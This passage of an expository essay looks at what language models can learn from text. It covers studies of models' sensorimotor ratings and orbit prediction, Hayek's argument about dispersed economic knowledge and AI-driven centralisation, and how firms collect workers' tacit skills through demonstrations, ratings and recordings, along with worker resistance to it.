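Current models easily identify the usual colour of sheep. Some texts state it directly, at least in children's books, and the idiom "the black sheep of the family" is also a clue, because it makes sense only if most sheep are another colour. A model that has learned why people mention things can correct for some of what they leave out.

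Things people would rather not mention are harder to correct for. Horton and colleagues note that people choose what to post or record partly based on how it will make them look, that peer review filters published research, and that developers then select from both. If every account of a job describes the official procedure, a model may have little evidence of the shortcut that everyone takes. Complaints and anonymous forums will reveal some shortcuts, but probably not those that cause no trouble.

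### Smells and movements

The senses are a useful test, because people learn what a rose smells like by smelling one. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Each model received much the same instructions as the human participants and rated the words four times. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. An average of 33 people had rated each word in the smaller collection, according to *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study.

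People don't agree perfectly about such things, so Xu and colleagues used human disagreement as the standard. For each type of rating, they asked whether a model resembled individual people less than those people resembled each other. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that it did.

| Type of rating | Example for "flower" | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
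| Not directly about the senses or movement | How arousing is it? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did worst on movement, as one would expect from Collins's account of somatic tacit knowledge. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training came closer to people on vision and on related qualities such as touch. Training on images cannot fully explain the results, though, because GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement, and Gemini had none.

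A model might also have relevant knowledge but fail to use it when rating words. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of examples drawn from human ratings of 2,358 English words. They then evaluated it on 1,572 words. Their main measure compares how the model and people rank pairs of words by similarity, and a score of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

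Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.192 to 0.724. Fine-tuning on ratings of Dutch words raised the score for English words to 0.577. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the model's score for movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. For the word "shouter", the original model gave fairly uniform ratings, while the fine-tuned one gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth, as people do. The model improved much less when Wu and colleagues trained it on questions and answers instead of ratings.

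A few thousand ratings could hardly teach a model about the senses from scratch, and Dutch ratings could not help with English unless the model already connected the two languages. So part of the gap that Xu and colleagues found may come from models not using what they have learned. This gives some support to the view that text carries enough traces to infer the rest, but GPT-4o-mini also accepts images and may have learned some of this from them.

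These ratings capture only a small part of what people know through their senses. For example, someone can know that people experience milk mainly through taste without being able to tell whether it has gone sour.

### Orbits without gravity

Physicists know what causes an orbit, so researchers can check a model's inferences about it exactly, which they can't do for the causes of a guest's complaint. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

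Newton explained such orbits with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict the force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

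Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing pieces. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict the next move but had lost other details of the board. A language model could lose information about people in the same way. If two different states of mind lead people to write the same things, training doesn't push the model to distinguish them, even if someone helping those people in person would need to.

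Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the original study represented space. The study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. The network never learned this accurately, so it could not work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

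Their network then predicted orbits well, but its method depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. It was in effect following Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. With only two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly. Two are enough because, over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's law gives approximately

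**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*) Δ*t*² / |**r**(*t*)|³,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, *M* is the sun's mass and *G* is the gravitational constant. The next position depends only on the current one and the one before.

The network that used ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a long stretch of orbit is less sensitive to noise than two points. Training found a real and useful regularity, but not the one that would help with a different question, such as what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. Similarly, a model might predict dinner conversations from the conventions of novels and still misjudge what a real guest wants. Web text is far more varied than a set of orbits, which should make such shortcuts less successful, but nobody knows how much variety is enough for any particular piece of knowledge.

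Newton's law appears many times in the text used to train large language models, but that did not solve the problem either. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of mid-2025, a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the planet and the sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. Later models may well do better, but these failed to recognise that a law in their training text applied.

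Models have had more success when the hidden cause was something familiar. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could afterwards identify the city as Paris. It had already learned roughly where Paris was, so it only had to work out that Paris fitted the distances. Many facts about a household are similarly familiar. For example, a model trained on text about vegetarians could recognise one from a few remarks about dinner. The lost method of making limestone-based bricks in Bengaluru is a harder case, because a model would have to work out an unfamiliar method from whatever people wrote about the bricks.

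## The view that economic knowledge cannot be gathered in one place

Even if a language model could infer from scattered texts how craftsmen in Bengaluru made their limestone-based bricks, a builder could not use it to work out how many to order this month. That depends on which sites are about to start work, who has unsold stock and what other materials cost today. Many economists think, following an argument first made about socialism, that nobody can gather this kind of knowledge in one place, whether in a ministry or a computer.

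### What a planner would need to know

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not use its resources efficiently, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how the board would get the information.

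The board would need to know what resources exist, what people can make from them and how much people want each result. Hayek accepted that anyone who knew all this could find the best plan by logic alone. In that plan, the marginal rate of substitution between any two goods, the amount of one that makes up for losing a little of the other, must be the same in all their uses. If one factory could replace a lost tonne of tin with two tonnes of aluminium and another would need five, the board should move tin from the first to the second until the two rates match.

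No planner has these figures, because each person knows only a small part of them. Hayek gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed schedule) that would otherwise sail half-empty. Other people know of a machine standing idle, or of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies. Such knowledge can be as useful as a better technique, but it may be worthless by next week. Hayek argued that official statistics can't convey it, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter for a particular decision.

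Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change. If nothing changed, a planner would have to collect the facts only once. He noticed that totals, such as a country's output, are much steadier than the details behind them, but he warned economists not to conclude that the details need no managing. Goods keep arriving because people make new arrangements every day, such as when one supplier fails to deliver and another takes its place.

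He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions. But they also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and in his account they learn it from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin. Either way tin becomes scarcer and its price rises, say from $20 to $25 a kilogram (the figures are invented). A can-maker who could switch to aluminium values tin at only $22, so she stops buying it. A solder-maker with no good substitute would pay up to $40, so he keeps buying. The can-maker's orders for aluminium then push up its price, and other people who use aluminium start to use less of it too.

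The tin goes where people value it most, although neither manufacturer has heard about the mine and nobody asked the can-maker for her figure of $22. Hayek called prices "a system of telecommunications" and compared producers to an engineer watching a few dials. He thought the system worked imperfectly, and less well when prices were slow to change.

### Scattered, tacit or not yet in existence

People cite Hayek for three claims: that economic knowledge is too scattered to collect, that it is too tacit to report, and that some of it does not exist until people face real choices and prices. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that enthusiasts for AI planning blur the differences between kinds of knowledge. The differences matter here because more data does not help equally with all three problems.

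Data collection and fast networks can bring scattered knowledge together. A tracking system can record that a ship is half-empty, and a supermarket's tills can record which branch sells the most peppermint ice cream. Web text helps little with such facts, because a model that finished training in the spring cannot have read about a ship that sails in the autumn. But the model could look up the ship in a live database if the owner gave it access. The remaining obstacles are the cost of recording such facts and people's reluctance to share them.

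Data may also help with tacit knowledge, though how much is harder to say. The Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a local business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She could not list the cues in his posture and speech that made her suspicious. A planner could reply that a model might learn the same cues from recordings of many such meetings. Some cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill.

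The Cosmos Institute answers that driving is mostly seeing and moving, while the manager is interpreting another person's intentions and will suffer if she gets them wrong. It adds that somebody has to decide what to record, which already takes judgement. That is true of a form with ten boxes, but less so of a video, which captures many things nobody chose to single out. A model trained on such videos and on which borrowers later defaulted might find cues the manager had never noticed, though only a trial could show whether it would match her.

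More data cannot supply knowledge that does not exist yet. Hayek (1968), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". The can-maker may never have worked out what tin was worth to her until the price rose and she had to choose. Boettke and Giguère (2026), in *Markets and Machines*, regard prices as the results of bargaining and competition, so on their view an algorithm can't obtain prices without the bargaining that produces them.

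The Cosmos Institute's main example is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's market research repeatedly found that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, went ahead anyway, and the Walkman sold so well that it changed how people listened to music. The Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led Sony to make it, because part of the demand arose only once the Walkman existed.

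However, Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars, which gave him some evidence of what they wanted, and a model could have picked up the same evidence. So data can improve a guess about what people will want, but it can't replace the trial that shows whether the guess was right. An AI system could run the trial itself by launching a product and watching the sales, but it would then be taking part in a market, which Hayek said somebody had to do.

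The economist Israel Kirzner told a story that gives more reason for optimism about AI. A mother buys a toy for her teething child for five dollars, then realises that it is only marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not thought of using them. Kirzner took this to show that entrepreneurs need alertness as well as information. But the missing idea was a combination of familiar things, and a language model that has read about marbles and keeping children amused could well have suggested it.

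### Knowledge that people have reasons to hide

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning researcher, takes a similar position in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025). He says we can think of a language model as a culture as easily as a person, because it is built from what a vast number of people have written. He expects future AI systems to look less like a single assistant and more like a market, in which many people and machines have different information and different goals.

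Statisticians usually worry about uncertainty that comes from having only a sample, which a larger sample reduces. Jordan points out that a larger sample does not solve the problem when one side of a deal knows something and gains by concealing it. For example, when an online marketplace decides which products to sell, the suppliers know more than it does about which of their products are good, and they hope some poor ones will pass its tests. A bigger archive of what suppliers say about their products would not help the marketplace much.

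The marketplace could instead offer a menu of contracts, in which a supplier who pays part of the cost of testing earns more if the product passes. Jordan cites a proof by Bates and colleagues that suppliers cannot profit from sending in bad products if, and only if, each contract's payoff has the form of an *e*-value. This is a number calculated from the test data whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad:

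E[*e* | bad product] ≤ 1.

Someone who bets $100 on a bad product can expect to get back at most $100. This gives suppliers a reason to choose contracts that fit what they privately know, even though nobody has asked them to reveal it.

Jordan wants people to combine large central models with what he describes as "local, contextual, and fleeting" knowledge, and one of his methods shows how. Suppose a model predicts that an owner's thousand shops will sell an average of 500 tubs of ice cream each. She counts the real sales in forty of them and finds that the predictions were too high by 60 on average. She can correct the estimate to 440, and the spread of the forty errors helps her judge how far to trust it. The method, called prediction-powered inference, needs only a few local measurements, but someone has to collect them.

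Economists of the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, hold a stronger form of this view. Boettke and Giguère expect firms to use AI for logistics and stock control but deny that it could replace markets. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* (2025) adds that AI cannot bear entrepreneurial risk. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) argues that a planned economy would eliminate the entrepreneurs who drive markets and that no AI could recreate them. The economist Sinclair Davidson accepts that AI can help people process more information but still rejects central planning.

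These arguments support keeping markets more than they support limits on what a model can learn. A firm could let an AI system buy and sell with the firm's own money, and the owners would bear the risk of its mistakes. The Austrians' reasoning would still apply to a single system that replaced all the firms, since nobody would be left to bid against it.

At least one AI company, Thinking Machines, has taken up the same ideas. Its *The Future Worth Building Is Human* compares training one model for everybody to central planning. The company argues that a machine can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden, but that a chef or a shopkeeper keeps producing new know-how by working. It therefore wants each organisation to train its own models. It also sells the tools for doing so, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion.

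### How AI could move control to the centre

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the situation Hayek described, even if Hayek was right at the time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model this idea mathematically in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask who should own the assets of a business, such as a chain of two cafés with a manager in each and a headquarters. Ownership matters because no contract can specify how hard a manager should work at learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so she will put in the effort only if she expects to gain from it.

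The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much effort to invest, with each additional unit costing more than the last. Finally they produce something and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it would add on joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that more effort always helps but with diminishing returns, that one party's effort never makes another's less valuable, and that the managers can cooperate only through headquarters.

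There are six possible orders. A manager comes last in two of them, and directly after headquarters but before the other manager in one. In the remaining three, headquarters has not arrived yet, so she can add only what she could produce alone. Let *G* be what a little more of her effort adds when all three work together, and *P* what it adds when she works with headquarters using only her own café. Her reward for that effort is then

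- ⅓*G* + ⅙*P* + ½*αP* if she owns her café,
- ⅓*G* + ⅙*λP* if headquarters owns both cafés.

Here *α* is the fraction of *P* she could achieve without headquarters, between 0 and 1, and *λ*, which is at least 1, is how many times as much her effort is worth when one owner coordinates both cafés. Central ownership gives her the larger reward if *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. If she could achieve a fifth of *P* alone, for example, coordination would have to make her effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns everything, so central ownership can be the better arrangement even when *λ* is somewhat lower.

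Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's local knowledge. Each manager knows things about her customers that nobody can transfer to headquarters, and her café is useless without that knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager is working with it, the other café stands idle and there is nothing to coordinate. The working manager's reward no longer includes the multiplier *λ*, and she also loses the ½*αP* she would have had as an owner. Headquarters has the same reason to invest as before. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however valuable coordination might have been.

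AI changes this result if it can codify what the managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite software that digitises old records, models that learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and patterns in data that no person could have found. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the ovens, the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* applies again.

The other change concerns how much headquarters can process. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés at once, central ownership wins if

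*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

This version assumes that the managers are all alike. With a hundred cafés and *α* at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs *λ* to be above 12. That threshold falls to about 2.4 if it can handle fifty, and to 1.2 if it can handle them all. Models that can take in thousands of pages at once, or search a large database for the relevant facts, raise *K*.

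### When control stays dispersed

In the model, managers keep control if AI cannot codify their knowledge, if they could do nearly as well alone, if coordination adds little, or if headquarters cannot keep up with the information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say some of these conditions may persist because people are still better at reading faces, handling rare cases with little data, and perhaps understanding very individual tastes. But they expect these advantages to shrink.

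Even if machines made every decision, distance would favour some local control. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. AI agents would also meet situations that nobody foresaw when writing their contracts. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can also keep control dispersed, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. Rapid change may favour local decisions for a while, because it makes quick reactions to local events more valuable.

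Most of the evidence so far comes from older technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers made less than 15% of the sector's sales in the 1970s and now make over 40%.

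These examples show that information technology can move decisions to the centre, but not that anyone had codified the local managers' tacit knowledge. Mrs. Fields may have managed without some of what its managers knew and found that standard cookies sold well enough. Large retailers may also have grown for other reasons, such as their power to bargain with suppliers.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that knowledge can also flow from headquarters to local businesses. In a franchise, many local decisions are already in a manual, while headquarters has the tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge easy to copy, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this but think headquarters will usually keep its advantage where the parts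 of a business depend heavily on one another. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on who gets access to the best AI, and Goldfarb expects it to spread as widely as personal computers and mobile phones did.

Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism. Walmart plans centrally inside a market. It can decide how much detergent to send to a store partly because competing manufacturers have already given it prices, and a planner for the whole economy would have no such outside prices.

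The model also assumes that a manager already has her knowledge when the parties decide who will own what. In the model, she learns more only through her own effort, and she may make less effort if headquarters takes the café and a copy of what she knows. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises work by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on the same danger for society as a whole. When people learn about their own problems, they also add to shared knowledge, which could gradually disappear if AI agents remove the reason to learn. A company that recorded everything its managers knew in 2026 might then have little new knowledge to record in 2036.

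### The older case for planning by computer

Long before language models existed, some socialists hoped that computers would make central planning workable. In the 1960s Lange described the market as a primitive calculating device and said a computer could solve its equations in under a second. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for planning. It would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the government never built it.

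In *Calculation, Complexity and Planning* (1993), William Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell made the case in more technical detail. They proposed measuring the cost of goods by the labour time needed to make them, and argued that the computers of the day could do the calculation if programmers chose efficient methods.

A simplified example shows why the arithmetic is manageable. Let *A* be a table of how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other, *y* a list of the goods that people should finally receive, and *x* the total output of each product. Each industry has to supply both the other industries and the final users, so

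*x* = *Ax* + *y*.

With a million products, the standard textbook method would take very roughly 10¹⁸ steps. But if an average product directly needs only a hundred others, nearly all of the table is zeros, and computing *Ax* takes about 10⁸ multiplications. A program can start with a guess for *x*, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result until it barely changes. A few dozen rounds would usually be enough, and a laptop can do them in a minute or so.

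This answers the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who worried that the equations for a modern economy would be too numerous to solve, but the planner still has to find out what to put in the table. Last year's records show how much tin the can-maker used, but not how much she could do without. If the planner asks her, she has a reason to exaggerate her needs, which is Jordan's problem of hidden information again.

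Cockshott and Cottrell complain that even economists who don't especially favor free markets tend to treat Hayek's case against planning as final. In *Against Hayek* (2007), they also discuss his comparison of prices to a telecommunications system and the information that prices lose. They have a point, because a can-maker cannot tell from a higher tin price whether the shortage will last a week or ten years, and she would want to know before rebuilding her production line. Firms already look beyond prices to trade news, long-term contracts and conversations with suppliers. A central body that published good forecasts could help them without taking over their decisions.

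### What it could mean to model an economy

When people say that AI will model the economy, they may mean that it will forecast economic totals, simulate people and firms, or decide who gets what. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, whom Boettke and Giguère criticise, wants to use data on every business on Earth to simulate how businesses make decisions. His main aims are to foresee financial crashes and improve climate policy, which is very different from telling each business what to do.

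To forecast how much tin a country will use next year, an analyst needs past figures and some idea of what makes them change, but she doesn't need to know which factories will use the tin. As Hayek warned, though, the total is steady partly because thousands of people keep adjusting to one another, so a forecast based on past figures may fail if something stops them from adjusting.

A simulation needs to capture how different kinds of firms respond when tin becomes more expensive. Web text may contain much of this information, in textbooks, trade magazines and managers' complaints, and the simulated can-maker only has to be typical of real ones. The simulation can also produce a price for tin, but that price depends on how its designers or a language model made the buyers and sellers behave. If real firms have found a substitute that nobody has written about, the simulated price will be wrong.

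Somebody who allocates tin has to know that a particular can-maker has three weeks' supply left and that her aluminium line is out of order until Thursday, and has to judge whether she is telling the truth about either.

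## The view that the missing knowledge can be collected at work

If the can-maker let a model read her stock records and maintenance log, it could find out how much tin she has left and when her aluminium line will be working again. Many companies hope to collect skills in much the same way. People who take this view accept that web text leaves out most of how people do their jobs. They expect to get the rest from workplaces, through examples, ratings and recordings, and by letting models practise.

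Recording people who are already at work would cost far less than Mahoney's interviews. Nobody would have to guess which questions to ask, since a recording captures whatever the job requires. Firms already have much of the equipment. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which about 90% of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way, and 75% said they collected data on them through surveillance tools.

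### How a skill becomes training data

The simplest method is demonstration. A developer pays an accountant to do a task that an assistant might be given, such as reconciling two sets of accounts, and trains the model to produce what she produced. The penalty is the same −log *p* as in pretraining, but the text now comes from someone doing the job instead of someone writing about it. She may include a step that no textbook mentions because everyone in her trade takes it for granted. Collins calls this relational knowledge, and demonstrations are a good way to collect it. However, the finished accounts don't show which odd entries she noticed and decided to ignore.

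Ratings can capture some of that judgement. The accountant compares two attempts, A and B, and chooses the better one. A reward model gives the attempts scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and a common formula turns these into the probability that she prefers A:

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that she will choose A. If she chooses B, the penalty is −log 0.27, or about 1.3, and training moves the scores closer together. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect whatever influenced people's choices, including things they could not have named.

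The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes a trial at Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm whose staff search news stories and financial documents for anything that might affect their decisions. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT got this right only about half the time, and better prompts didn't help. The firm then used its own experts and data to fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model, which got it right about 85% of the time. The experts seem to have taught the model by example a judgement they could not put into a prompt. But some of the improvement may have come from simpler information that somebody could have written down with more effort, such as which companies the firm cares about.

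Recordings show how people work as well as what they produce. Cullen and colleagues describe software that records an office worker copying data between forms and generating reports, then builds a program to repeat the routine. In call centres, companies often label each transcript with the length of the call and whether the agent was a recognised top performer. A model that only learned to predict the next message would imitate both good and bad agents, but with these labels it can learn what the best ones do differently.

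Recordings are less useful for somatic knowledge. A camera would show Tom pressing the leg of lamb, but not how firm it felt. A sensor on his thumb might record the pressure, but someone would have to think to attach one.

Office assistants produce another kind of record. Suppose an engineer uses one to find out why a system keeps crashing. Her report might contain only the cause and the repair. *Workers Are Afraid AI Will Take Their Jobs* points out that the assistant's records can also show which questions she asked first, how she changed her search when it failed, and perhaps how she reasoned from the symptom to the cause. Such records accumulate as people work, so they can include local knowledge that was true only for the past week. They can also track changes in what colleagues expect of one another, which is part of Collins's collective kind of knowledge. But they leave out whatever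 the engineer learned by talking to someone in the corridor.

A model that practices on checkable tasks can develop know-how that no person taught it and that may not resemble any person's. In principle, this could even produce a substitute for somatic knowledge, because a computer can easily check whether a simulated bicycle has fallen over. Practice works less well for collective knowledge. No automatic test can determine whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, so developers still have to ask people who know the customs.

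### What customer-support agents learned from their best colleagues

The main field evidence that a model can pass on the habits of good workers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions by text chat for a large business software company. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, that followed each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

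Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and after two months in the job, agents with the assistant did as well as agents without it did after more than six months. The most skilled and experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

One would expect this pattern if the assistant was spreading what the best agents already knew. The chats also suggest this, because weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. When the assistant went down because of a fault, agents still worked faster than they had before they first used it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. So they had learned something and were not only copying. The assistant helped most with fairly rare problems, which an agent seldom practises.

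Some of the gain may not have come from colleagues, because the assistant also improved the agents' English, particularly outside the United States, and a model could have learned good English from the web. The study also can't separate Collins's kinds of knowledge. An experienced agent may know an obscure fix that nobody has added to the manual, which she could easily write down if somebody asked. She may also have a way of calming angry customers that she couldn't describe. There is some sign that the assistant passed on this second kind of knowledge, since customers became politer and asked for a manager less often.

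A randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba had more mixed results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents who handle matters such as returns and refunds on its shopping site Taobao. Alibaba gave randomly chosen agents an assistant it had trained partly on service chats. Those agents finished chats sooner and received better ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. Taobao's agents already had a searchable library of replies and standard procedures, so there may have been little unwritten knowledge about solutions left to spread.

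The weakest agents again gained most, while the best fifth did worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back for help. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that the best ones spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. They suspect that it interrupted a way of working that had served these agents well. If so, the assistant had not captured their skill at handling several chats, and it made that skill harder to use.

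### Judging professional work

In customer support a person still decides what to send, but in other tests the model does the work alone. For GDPval, which OpenAI launched in autumn 2025, professionals from 44 occupations set tasks from their own work, and other experts compared the model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. At the launch, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the human's in nearly half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the same autumn, used whole freelance projects, including animations and architectural designs. The best system completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept.

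Those scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026, but the gap between them is still informative. Someone who sets a self-contained task has already decided what matters and put most of it in the brief, whereas someone working on a long project has to keep making those decisions and notice when the product has gone wrong.

Choosing experiments requires judgement that scientists often call taste, and students mostly learn it by working with someone who has it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models' taste on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for pretraining. The model described each experiment in words, and another AI system, the same one throughout, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, paid them to read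 up beforehand, and had at least two attempt each problem under the same conditions. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Roughly, if the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result, the model needed 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

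The experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much the outcome varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Neither the models nor the experts produced anything that Jaffe and Sherburn counted as an invention, and most of the experts' entries combined known methods.

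This is strong evidence that a model can acquire a judgement people usually learn through apprenticeship, but weaker evidence that anyone has to collect it from experts at work. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training for this judgement directly, in which case it may have come with general improvements in the models. Their problems also had fast, reliable scores, like the checkable tasks models practise on. When the researchers hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts did not try the harder version. The test also did not cover choosing which problems are worth studying, which many scientists would consider the most important part of taste.

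In that test, a capable AI system carried out whatever experiment the model described. A human beginner may find it harder to follow good advice. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, and models have improved since. But the result fits Polanyi's account, in which a pupil has to discover through her own efforts what the instructions leave out. Novices have to carry out advice about handling equipment themselves, whereas a support agent can send a suggested reply as it stands.

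### Reasons to keep knowledge back

Workers may withhold their knowledge. In a survey experiment with 1,039 employed Americans, Cullen and colleagues found that more than 80% knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that went beyond their firm's documents and training materials. Everyone watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only one group's video explained that companies can train it on records of employees' work. That group was less willing to document their work and more inclined to avoid monitoring.

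A later version of the experiment involved money, which matters because people do not always do what they say in surveys. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that the researchers offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Among those who had learned that such data could train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Survey answers are worth much less than a career's experience, so this may understate how strongly people would protect what they know about their jobs. But refusing an employer is harder than refusing a survey company, so fewer might refuse at work.

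Cullen and colleagues argue that withholding knowledge can be rational for workers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an employee produces $100,000 a year for her firm, which would get nothing from her position if she left. If they split the value equally, she earns $50,000. If the firm then uses her work to train a system that could produce $60,000 a year without her, she adds only $40,000, and her half falls to $20,000. She would do better to hide some of what she knows this year, even if the firm produces less.

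In the survey, 70% of the workers who had learned about AI training wanted the right to sell their own data. The researchers' model suggests this right could leave them worse off. If ten colleagues know much the same things, a firm that has nine sets of records has little need for the tenth, so no single worker can ask much for hers. Each sale also weakens the other workers' bargaining position. In the model, workers would do better to bargain as a group, although it leaves out the disagreements that a real union would have.

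Some Meta employees put up this kind of resistance in 2026. Gans and Landry (2026) recount in *Training Your Replacement* that in April the company began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to train AI, while it was cutting about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June the company had scaled it back.

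Employees can also resist without protesting openly. They can keep up their output while leaving unusual cases unlabelled or talking to customers where nothing is recorded. In the latest version of the survey by Cullen and her co-authors, 91% of workers could name at least one way to limit what their employer records. Gans and Landry propose paying workers a bonus once the system has learned the job. But workers would have to trust the firm to pay it, and the firm could save money by denying that the system had needed their help.

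Some workers seem to object specifically to sharing their expertise with AI. Lee (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked knowledge workers to put their expertise into written materials and then decide whether other people or AI systems could reuse them. The intended user mainly affected whether workers shared anything, and had less effect on what they shared. They thought about being helpful when the materials were for people, but worried about losing control and being replaced when the materials were for AI.

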